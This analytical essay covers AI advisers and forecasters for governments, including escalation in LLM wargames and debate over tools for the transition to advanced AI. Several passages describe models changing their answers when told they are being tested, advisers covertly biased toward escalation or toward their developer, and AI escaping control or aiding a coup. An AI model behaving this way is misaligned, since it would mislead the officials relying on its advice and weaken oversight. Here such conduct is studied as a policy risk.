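Researchers can't create real foreign crises to test AI advisers, so they have put language models in charge of simulated countries. In an influential early study, Rivera and colleagues (2024) tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0. In each simulation, one model played eight countries for 14 days, choosing from 27 actions. The actions were scored from −2 for steps such as peace talks to 60 for nuclear escalation. All five models tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) cites other work from 2024 in which models were often more aggressive than people and gave inconsistent answers. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) adapts Rivera and colleagues' design to study legal risk and moral harm.

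A follow-up paper, *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025), suggests that users can easily reduce escalation. Elbaum and Panter repeated part of the experiment ten times per setting with a small model from Mistral. The average escalation score fell from 6.37 to 2.76 when they told the model to write down its private thoughts about de-escalation before it acted, and to 3.33 when they made its choice of words less random.

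Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature. But their simulation did not measure whether countries achieved their aims, so a country could score well by giving up something vital. And if fewer than 50 extra words can more than halve a model's escalation score, different wording might raise it.

In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), newer models played the leaders of two nuclear powers. Three models played 21 games with 329 turns in total. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and chose one of 30 actions, from surrender to all-out nuclear war, without seeing the other's choice. A random accident sometimes replaced an action with a more severe one.

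| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Games in which it reached tactical nuclear use | Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% | 14% |

The wins exclude games between two copies of the same model. At least one side reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 95% of games. GPT-5.2 never chose all-out war, but accidents twice pushed its already extreme choices to that level. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

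The game's rules encouraged escalation. The side that took the more severe action gained territory in proportion to the difference in severity, and enough territory won the game, although both sides also lost forces in combat. A model that escalated was therefore often playing well. The results are weaker evidence of what it would do, or recommend, if the consequences were as severe as in a real nuclear crisis.

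GPT-5.2 escalated much further in games with a deadline, which is more relevant to anyone choosing an adviser. On Payne's scale, where all-out war is 1,000, the median of its highest action per game was 175 without a deadline and 900 with one. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so Payne can't be sure that time pressure caused the whole change, and there were few games. Still, an agency that tested a model only in slow crises could misjudge how it would behave in a fast one.

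Models also answer differently when told they are being tested. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models to rate their willingness to start a war in 32 scenarios, ten times each, with and without the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values". Adding the sentence lowered the average rating from 20.7 to 7.3 on a scale from 0 to 100, and every model's average fell.

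The reasons for the ratings changed too. The probability of success had the largest influence on the ratings of 17 of the 20 models without the sentence, whereas civilian casualties had the largest influence for 12 models when it was included. The models had mostly become less sensitive to success and domestic support, rather than more sensitive to civilian deaths. Chupilkin does not claim that any model was deceiving the tester, but a government could still approve an AI adviser based on an openly labelled safety test and then receive different advice in use.

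Models' decisions can also be compared with people's, though matching people doesn't necessarily mean deciding well. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on the same four crisis exercises that groups of business students had played. In the first round, each model picked the same action as the students 25% to 54% of the time. In the second round, agreement fell to between 16% and 33%, about what random choice would produce with three to six options.

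Part of that fall may come from the mix of exercises. The wildfire exercise produced the most agreement and had only one round, so it raised the first-round figures but not the second-round ones. The students were not experienced officials, so a model that disagreed with them may have made the better choice.

### From an AI leader to an AI adviser

In these simulations, the model's choice takes effect directly, whereas an adviser has to persuade someone to act on its recommendation. Suppose officials would escalate in 10% of crises on their own, and an AI recommends escalation in 60%. If they follow the AI in a random 20% of crises and otherwise decide as they would have anyway, they will escalate in 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 10% = 20% of crises. If they accept its advice only when they already agree with it, they will still escalate in 10%.

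A simulation can therefore show what advice officials might receive and what makes it change, such as a deadline or a sentence about testing. It may also reveal options that the advice leaves out. These omissions matter because officials can reject a reckless proposal but may never consider a concession that nobody mentions. Payne's models might have listed concessions if asked for all the options, which would be easy to test.

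*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that people at the US Military Academy had more realistic views of AI than the general public and were less prone to automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's output too readily. Training may explain the difference, but people who enter a military academy also differ from the public in many other ways.

A better test would put officials through the same simulated crisis and randomly assign each of them no AI, an ordinary AI adviser, or an AI adviser secretly instructed to favour escalation. If the last group escalated no more than the others, people would be an effective check on bad advice in that exercise. Having a human make the decision would offer little reassurance if that group escalated much more.

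### Barriers inside the institution

Secrecy restricts which tools officials can use. Much of the Foreign Office's work involves information that requires high-level security clearance, according to Scale Factory, a consultancy that builds AI systems with it. Even a search query can reveal what a ministry is worried about. A forecasting tool cut off from the internet would be safer, but the AIA Forecaster did far worse in its live test without search, so someone would have to keep copying recent news onto the secure network. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether a tool worked.

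Accountability can make officials prefer vague language. If an official disregards a warning and the event happens, an inquiry can assign blame more easily when the warning gave a 20% chance than when it said only that there was "a real possibility". The diplomatic newsletter Ambassador at Large advises readers to identify scenarios and assess risks instead of making forecasts, though it also suggests consulting prediction markets. Scenarios are useful for planning, but a list that includes both an outbreak and no outbreak will be correct whatever happens.

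An institution could make numerical forecasts less threatening to officials by judging them on many forecasts together, never on a single miss. It could also ask the AI for its reasons, since one person interviewed by Samotin and colleagues said readers struggled to interpret probabilities without an explanation. But as Chupilkin notes, earlier research has found that a model's explanation can leave out what influenced its answer.

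Officials may also ignore a forecast because the question is too narrow. One interviewee complained that forecasting programmes made analysis "more accurate rather than more useful", because they chose questions that could be scored. Mantic's co-founder says the most advanced models can now write their own questions. A minister who asks whether a region is stable could get forecasts of 30 specific events there, but someone who knows her options still has to pick the few that would change her decision.

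Dependence on one supplier also creates problems, because staff may avoid even a good tool if they object to the company that sells it. Palantir leads a consortium with a seven-year, £330 million contract to help manage the health service's patient data. The Week reports that doctors are receiving advice on how to limit their use of the platform because of the company's controversial ties.

Suppliers can also have an interest in the decisions they inform. Insiders told Geoghegan, Bulman and Ramalho da Silva (*Blair bids to build own AI tools to rival Palantir*) that the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank that advises governments, is building decision-making tools for political leaders and intends to sell the tools to governments. Larry Ellison, who founded the software company Oracle, has given or pledged the institute £257 million. A government that bought such a tool would have good reason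 to check its advice on buying software, in case it favours Oracle.

Britain is trying to depend less on foreign suppliers. It will own the tools that AI experts build for it with $1 million from Meta, according to CMS's *UK deploys AI experts to upgrade public services and boost national security* (2026). On 2 December 2026 it also announced the first two contracts in a £180 million programme to buy from British AI companies. Those companies keep the intellectual property, according to the Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs*, so Britain may still find them hard to replace.

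Buying from two forecasting companies may not help much, because both may use the same underlying model. Mantic, for example, adapts models from other laboratories. Chupilkin warns that companies can change such models without notice, so a tool that passed a ministry's tests in March might behave differently in September. The ministry could check for changes by running the tool every month on a private set of old cases.

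### A trial that would measure decisions

A ministry with many regional offices could test whether an AI tool improves its decisions about, for example, which local health projects to fund. It would pair offices of similar size and past performance, then toss a coin to decide which office in each pair got the tool. Assigning whole offices is safer than assigning individuals because colleagues would share the tool's answers. The other offices would get equal training time and a paper checklist, so extra attention alone could not explain the result.

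Before each decision takes effect, the official would record the options she considered, the probabilities she assigned, her choice and her reasons. An assistant would put all the records into the same format and remove any mention of AI. Two reviewers would then score each decision independently, without knowing which office made it or how it turned out.

The reviewers might recognise an AI's style or prefer its polished prose. The researchers should therefore ask them to guess which offices had the tool. If they guess right much more than half the time, the blinding has failed. Every office should also receive a few test cases with planted errors, such as a vaccine trial that measured antibodies instead of infections. Counting the errors each office catches gives the trial some ground truth.

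The tool's logs would help to show where its output stops influencing a decision. For each decision, they should record when the output arrived, whether the official opened it and what she changed afterwards. The ministry's files would show whether the final decision included that change.

Such a trial needs many decisions. Suppose reviewers judge 60% of ordinary decisions to be sound, and the ministry wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 70% at the usual 5% significance level. If decisions were independent, each group would need about 350 decisions. But decisions from the same office tend to be alike. With ten decisions per office and a correlation of 0.1 between them, that number is multiplied by 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, giving about 670 decisions from 67 offices in each group.

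The main comparison should include offices that had the tool and ignored it, because a ministry that buys the tool will have such offices too. If officials used it for only a fifth of their decisions, a gain of 10 percentage points in those decisions would shrink to 2 points overall. Detecting the smaller gain would take about 25 times as many decisions, so it makes sense to check first in a small pilot whether people use the tool.

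The trial should run for at least a second year, after the researchers have stopped visiting and the first enthusiastic managers have moved on. This would test whether the gain lasts under the institution's own incentives. The ministry could also track how many of the funded projects delivered what they promised, although luck and local conditions would make those results harder to interpret than the reviewers' scores. British officials can use the *Magenta Book*, the government's central guidance on evaluation. APO, an online policy library, lists the updated version of May 2026.

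A foreign ministry will never have 670 comparable crises in each group. It could give the tool to randomly chosen teams in realistic exercises and have experts judge the decisions without knowing which teams had the tool, but the participants would know that nobody would blame them for the result.

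## Whether such tools could help the transition to advanced AI

Supporters of AI forecasters, advisers and mediators hope for more than better decisions in ministries. Some of them argue that these tools could help humanity through the transition to advanced AI, the period in which AI systems become able to do almost all the work that people now do. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), by Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt, makes this case in detail. It treats rapid AI progress as the greatest source of existential risk today, meaning the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses most of its future. The argument has four premises:

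1. Much of the danger comes from avoidable mistakes and from failures to cooperate.
2. Better forecasts, advice and agreements would prevent some of these.
3. People can make the tools that provide them arrive sooner.
4. Even a few months could matter, if protective tools then arrive before the dangers they protect against.

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt conclude that perhaps 30% of the people who work on existential risk should already be focusing on such applications. That figure includes people who would work on forecasting and negotiation, as well as people who would build tools for particular threats, such as programs that automate AI safety research or detect dangerous pathogens.

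*Using AI to enhance societal decision making* (Qureshi, 2025), written for the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, is more cautious. It favours adding a few hundred people to the field, but rates the work "sometimes recommended" because few people have tried it and some projects could do harm. The article draws heavily on Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt's and acknowledges Vaintrob's input, so it is only partly an independent opinion.

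### Mistakes and real conflicts of interest

Lukas Finnveden, who proposed the measure of asymmetric persuasion, thinks most of the risk of AI systems seizing control from people comes from "unforced errors". In his view, hardly any powerful people want this, but many underestimate the risk. He writes in the same 2024 essay that his probability of an AI takeover would more than halve if he expected people to have well-calibrated beliefs about the risk.

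That estimate is a personal judgement, and it assumes that everyone's beliefs improve. Real tools would correct only some errors. In the previous section's invented ministry, the tool corrected 1.8 of 15 avoidable errors, or 12%. Suppose the risk of takeover is 20%, and would be 10% if nobody made such errors. Correcting 12% of them might cut the risk by about 1.2 percentage points. This is far less than halving the risk, but still worth a lot of effort because the loss would be so large.

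The main objection to the first premise is that leaders often lack incentives rather than information. Suppose a company can earn an extra 5 billion by releasing an AI system before it finishes testing. A disaster would cost the company 20 billion and everyone else 980 billion. Early release is then a mistake for society as a whole if the chance of disaster is above 0.5%, but for the company only if it is above 25%. If an excellent forecaster puts the chance at 2%, the company can believe the forecast and still expect to profit from releasing early. A law that made it pay for the whole loss would change its decision.

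This objection is weaker when the disaster would also kill the people who run the company, and Finnveden has such disasters in mind. But even then, people who agree on the facts can disagree about what to do. *Epistemics and coordination*, an essay on the forum LessWrong by a supporter of this work, points out that some people would accept a risk to everyone for a chance to save themselves or their families from death. Others would rather see humanity destroyed than see an enemy country win.

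Suppose that waiting ten years for advanced AI would cut the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 2%, and that the AI would cure most diseases of old age. A healthy 25-year-old would probably want to wait. An 85-year-old might prefer a 90% chance of a cure now to dying during the wait. They both accept the same forecast, so forecasting cannot settle their disagreement.

One reader replied to the essay that history is full of compromises over conflicts like these, and that people who gamble with everyone's lives basically have to lose. The history of compromise supports using negotiation tools, but stopping the gamblers requires someone with the power to do so, and better reasoning does not provide that power.

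Cooperation can also fail when everyone wants the same result. Two companies may each prefer that both slow down, but neither will go first without a way to check on the other. A trusted inspector could reduce this commitment problem. How much the tools can help therefore depends on how many dangerous choices come from mistakes or distrust rather than from people knowingly accepting risks to others. Neither side of the debate has measured this.

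### Whether people would trust the advice

*Project ideas* (Finnveden, 2024) gives three reasons to expect AI advice to improve people's beliefs. First, it may be possible to be more confident in an AI's honesty than in a person's, though this may require progress in controlling what AI systems aim for. Second, AI could investigate difficult questions much more thoroughly and cheaply. Third, researchers can control what an AI has read, and so test which methods lead it to the right answers.

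Forecasting tournaments provide some support for the third reason, at least for short-range questions. But a government facing advanced AI would mostly need conditional forecasts and forecasts of rare disasters and AI progress, which are much less reliable or harder to score.

Even accurate advice may go unused, as the intelligence agencies' forecasts did. Finnveden expects AI forecasting to spread more easily than human forecasting. He suspects that human forecasting spread slowly because experienced professionals were slow to change and good forecasting habits didn't give outsiders enough of an advantage to outcompete them. AI developers already measure performance in numbers, and he expects AI systems to eventually have so many other advantages over human experts that institutions will have strong reasons to use them.

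This plausibly explains why professionals were slow to adopt forecasting. But an AI forecaster could still fail if no office is willing to keep running it, as happened with the intelligence agencies' prediction market.

People may also be right to suspect a trick when they hear a seemingly faultless argument for a bizarre conclusion. *Epistemics and coordination* notes that many groups in history have used very convincing arguments to get their way. A minister would have the same reason for doubt if an AI told her to halt her country's most profitable industry. The essay adds that false beliefs can hold a group together, so its members may fight back when someone corrects them.

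The company that makes an AI adviser may also have an interest in what it advises. *Good AI epistemics as an offramp from the intelligence*, another LessWrong essay, imagines AI systems that warn people before AI development gets out of control. But it expects developers to have an incentive to train away concerns their models express about AI development. A company that sells AI advice could supply every government with an adviser that underestimates the danger of the company's own products.

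Finnveden suggests a test for such bias, like the paired test for flattery described earlier. An independent evaluator asks the model two questions that differ only in whether the answer affects the developer's interests, then checks whether the model becomes more evasive or relies on different sources. The test would not reveal a model that was too optimistic about all AI companies. To detect that, the evaluator could ask the model to judge similar safety records from an AI company and from another industry, such as aviation.

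### Making the tools arrive sooner

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt name four main levers for speeding up a particular application. The examples below are theirs.

| Lever | Example | What could limit the gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data and benchmarks | Collect records of past decision errors, or write tests for negotiation tools | People may disagree about the right answers |
| Scaffolds and extra training | Prepare a scaffold that works as soon as models are capable enough | The next model may not need it |
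| Computing power | Persuade AI companies and governments to spend more of it on protective research | Other uses may be more profitable |
| Adoption | Improve the interface, protect users' privacy and prepare institutions | Institutions change slowly |

Metaculus estimates that good scaffolds are worth about nine months of model progress in forecasting, which gives a rough idea of what the second lever can achieve there. Nobody has a comparable figure for negotiation or verification tools.

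Critics of the third premise object that companies will build useful tools anyway. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) concedes that commercial investment may fill many of the best opportunities, and that it may move elsewhere in response to charitable investment, cancelling out the effect. But it argues that markets can take a year or two to adjust, and that some useful tools have few paying customers. Qureshi gives the example of mRNA vaccines. The underlying technology was proven in the mid-2000s, but vaccines against COVID-19 did not arrive until late 2020.

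Investment firms and start-ups are already competing to build better AI tools for ordinary forecasting, so a charity that did the same would probably add little. It could do more by paying for tests of long-range or causal forecasts. These are harder to sell because customers can't easily check them, and tools for treaty verification have even fewer buyers.

Another objection is that stronger general models will overtake any specialized tool. Finnveden cites the "bitter lesson", the observation that AI methods that use more computing power tend to beat methods based on human expertise. He therefore recommends work that becomes more useful as computing power grows, such as having AI write thousands of forecasting questions and later determine the answers. He also suggests testing whether developers can train models on text in chronological order. Developers would have to choose this approach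 before an expensive training run, so smaller trials need to come first.

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt reply that a short-lived tool can still be worth building if it works during a critical period. This is true, but acting on it requires knowing roughly when that period will be. They also recommend prioritizing datasets, which later models can use, over scaffolds designed for one model.

By 2026, Forethought had revised its view of the main obstacles. *AI for AI for Epistemics* argues that AI could soon do much of the research and programming needed to build these tools, so anyone with enough computing power could build them quickly. The main obstacles would then be getting people to adopt and trust the tools, and finding ways to check their answers. If so, training officials or collecting expert judgements may be a better investment today than writing software, because both will still take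 people time even when AI can write the software in a day.

### What a few months could change

The fourth premise is about the order in which tools and dangers arrive. An AI treaty inspector available before a new AI-designed weapon could help countries agree not to build it. If the inspector arrives after several countries have the weapon, those countries would have more to give up in an agreement.

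The chance that a small speed-up reverses the order depends on how close the two dates are. Suppose the inspector is equally likely to arrive at any time from 24 months before the weapon to 24 months after it. Bringing the inspector forward by three months would then reverse the order in about 6% of cases (3 months out of 48). If the two dates were certain to be within six months of each other, the same speed-up would reverse the order in 25% of cases. If the inspector would otherwise be two years late, a three-month speed-up would not change the order.

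Supporters don't know which of these cases applies to a given tool. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) raises the further possibility that AI will have changed the economy and much else before the largest dangers arrive. A protective tool designed for the institutions of 2026 might fit poorly by then.

The date people start using a tool also matters more than the date developers finish it. Suppose developers can build the inspector nine months before the weapon, but governments take 18 months to approve the inspector. Finishing the software three months earlier would still leave it six months late. Halving the approval time would get it into use just in time.

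*Epistemics and coordination* makes a related criticism of the field's enthusiasm for start-ups. It says the most important changes probably depend on democratic oversight and international agreements, which are designed to resist technological fads. It also says that even an excellent start-up probably wouldn't make much difference to them. One reader replied that helping smaller groups, such as the executive branch or individual members of Congress, would be more practical. The author answered that democratic oversight is harder to achieve but too important to give up on.

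### Faster AI and stronger plotters

Work on protective tools could also speed up dangerous AI. A better forecasting system may help models plan, and a successful product may attract more investment into AI. *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* argues that negotiation tools and similar applications are peripheral to AI progress, so they should speed it up very little. Where the effect is larger, it recommends weighing the acceleration against the benefit of having the tool sooner.

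A project can speed up its own tool more than it speeds up dangerous AI and still leave the world less prepared overall. Suppose a project brings a verification tool forward by three months and dangerous AI forward by a week. The tool gains almost three months relative to dangerous AI. Suppose a forecasting project also brings its tool forward by three months, but improves planning so much that dangerous AI arrives two months sooner. Its tool gains only one month, and everyone working on laws, safety research or other defences loses two.

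Some people would prefer to slow down dangerous AI directly. According to the appendices, speeding up a useful tool is easier because anyone can start building one, while a slowdown fails if a single competitor refuses to join. But anyone can also speed up a harmful tool. Qureshi notes that the two strategies are compatible, and a verification tool could make it easier to agree on a slowdown.

A more serious worry is that better foresight and coordination also help people who seek power. Qureshi replies that few people have truly malicious aims and that most harmful decisions come from misunderstanding or failed cooperation, so widely available tools should prevent more harm than they cause.

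That reply gives too little weight to unequal access. According to *Epistemics and coordination*, tools that turn computing power into better decisions will mainly help those who have the most computing power. AI may eventually help everyone coordinate, but small groups are likely to manage it first, and their members can collude without unusual malice, as when two firms form a cartel because they want higher profits.

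The same tools could help prevent a military coup or help organize one. Suppose a country has ten commanders, and each will join a coup only if he expects at least six others to join. If a trusted public source reports that most commanders are loyal, nobody has a reason to join. But if seven disaffected commanders can use a private AI mediator to learn that the others are willing, without revealing themselves too soon, all seven may join.

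*Epistemic interventions are a promising way to reduce power*, a forum post that deliberately presents only the favourable case, cites research that treats coups as coordination games in which control of information is crucial. It also cites a finding that freedom of expression is usually among the first freedoms lost when a democracy declines. Both points support making reliable information widely available early, and explain why someone planning a coup would try to shut down or take over the tools that provide it.

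Wide access might not be enough either. In a discussion of *AI for societal uplift as a path to victory*, one participant asks why such tools wouldn't produce a few factions that are honest and peaceful internally but hostile to each other. Another suggests that people may need direct influence as well as help with reasoning. For example, a citizen with a good AI adviser but no vote could understand why a decision is bad and still be unable to stop it.

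Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt acknowledge that tools for making binding commitments are also dangerous. A government could use one to make a threat more credible, which may start a race to threaten first. Countries could also permanently commit to a choice they later recognise as a mistake. An agreement with an expiry date would reduce the second danger but would give the parties less assurance.

### When trust is hard to undo

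Finnveden thinks the early years of these tools matter because their effects may last. An organisation that starts early can build a record that later rivals lack. People who already reason well are also better at recognising which methods help them reason, so both good and bad reasoning habits may reinforce themselves.

The same persistence could make an early mistake permanent. *AI for AI for Epistemics* calls this "trust lock-in". A mediocre tool attracts many users because it comes first, its popularity makes it look trustworthy, and it then recommends itself over better tools. A company or political group could also gain this advantage deliberately by presenting a biased tool as neutral.

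Users could also have sensible reasons to stay with the older tool. It can take hundreds of questions to detect a real advantage in accuracy, so a ministry that had relied on one forecasting tool for years would at first have little evidence that a new one was better. It might never get such evidence for tools that check arguments or give moral advice.

Personal AI assistants could make people's opinions equally hard to change. Finnveden imagines people asking their assistants to keep them from being persuaded of views they find reprehensible. Some of those views may be correct, and the users would never hear the best arguments for them. Communities might also pressure their members to set up such filters.

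Forethought wants outsiders to be able to inspect how the tools work and measure how they behave, so that users can settle disputes about which to trust. It would also prefer the developers to be organisations whose incentives match the public interest. Since few such organisations can afford large amounts of computing power, it suggests they could instead evaluate the tools that richer companies build.

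A public evaluation helps only if people can act on it. A ministry that has built its procedures around one supplier may find it too expensive to switch, even after a bad evaluation. The ministry could make switching much cheaper by requiring suppliers to let it export its questions, forecasts and records in a standard format.

Forethought thinks careful developers shouldn't wait, because some tool will come first anyway, and if everyone who worries about lock-in holds back, a less careful developer will get the advantage. This argument is reasonable, but a careless developer could use it just as easily. An outside evaluation before launch would be better evidence of care than a developer's own account of its motives.

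Another danger is that the best-informed become steadily more powerful. An organisation with a superior forecaster could profit from its predictions, buy more computing power and improve the forecaster. In financial markets, its trades would move prices and so reveal some of what it knew. A government that used its forecaster to plan diplomacy would reveal much less, so its rivals might not notice that they had fallen behind. Finnveden therefore thinks companies, governments and opposition parties should get access to powerful tools at about the same time, so that they can check each other.

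Forethought also worries that people who rely on AI will gradually lose their critical skills. It offers no measurements of this, and the experiments on AI-assisted forecasting described earlier were too short to show it. Finnveden adds that false beliefs have always made it harder to gain and keep influence. If AI eventually makes all the important decisions, a leader could hold false beliefs without losing power, and would have little reason to think carefully.

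A ministry could measure the loss of skill with fairly little effort by asking officials to make one forecast in ten without AI and comparing their accuracy from year to year. This would also keep them in practice. If their unaided forecasts became much worse, the ministry would know that it could no longer rely on them to notice a faulty tool.

### The pacing debate of 2026

An open letter on pacing AI development appeared in July 2026, and several heads of AI companies called for a slower pace in September. On 25 September the United States and China announced a new dialogue on AI. These events are a rough test of whether the tools could have removed the obstacles to cooperation.

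Wording was a small obstacle that the diplomats dealt with themselves. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which match almost word for word. The White House named the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", after President Trump's preferred term for AI, while China called them the "AI Dialogue". Both governments announced a channel for reporting incidents. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the White House expected the dialogue to meet by November.

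Some of the remaining obstacles were gaps in information. Before the November summit in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks aimed to prevent misunderstandings, share good methods for testing advanced models and set up a direct way to warn of serious incidents, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Each government could use such a channel to give the other facts it lacks, for example that an attack on its computers came from an AI that had escaped control rather than from a government. The government receiving the message would still have to decide whether to believe it.

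In VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, said there was still a lack of concrete scenarios for how AI errors could start a war or make one worse. A tool that generates such scenarios could help, because a list of plausible accidents would give officials something to plan for even if the tool could not predict which war will happen.

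Trust was a larger problem. Bessent said that Trump and President Xi Jinping had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but neither government put this in a written statement after the talks. Even a written promise would be hard to check. An inspector might confirm that an officer approved every strike, but not that the officer considered any of them carefully. Liao thinks commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on AI recommendations unless there are clear limits.

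Conflicting interests were probably the largest obstacle. The United States wants to keep its technological lead and restricts China's access to advanced chips, though it licenses some sales. At the summit, Trump said his country opposed any international regulation that would "control or stifle" AI, which he called "almost completely good". A trusted forecast of the dangers might change that opinion, but it would have less effect on a government that accepted the forecast and still thought falling behind China was worse.

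There were plenty of warnings. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay about the risk of humanity losing control. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, shared it and asked how many more warnings lawmakers would need before they regulated the industry. The company heads who wanted a slower pace in September already believed that the risks were serious. They would have learned little from a forecast that confirmed this, but proof that their competitors were slowing down might have changed what they did.

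None of these four news reports mentions anyone using an AI forecaster, negotiation tool or mediator in the talks. Officials may have used them privately, but there is no public evidence that the tools contributed to the talks or that anyone tried them without success.

Finnveden suggests that people find it easier to agree on a method before they know its results, because nobody yet has a reason to reject it. In such a dialogue, the two governments could choose a set of questions about AI incidents over the next year, agree how to score the forecasts, and decide in advance how high a probability would lead them to meet again. Neither would trust a forecasting system the other had built, so each could run its own. If the two systems gave similar answers, both governments would have some reason to take the forecasts seriously, although models trained on much of the same text could make the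 same mistake.
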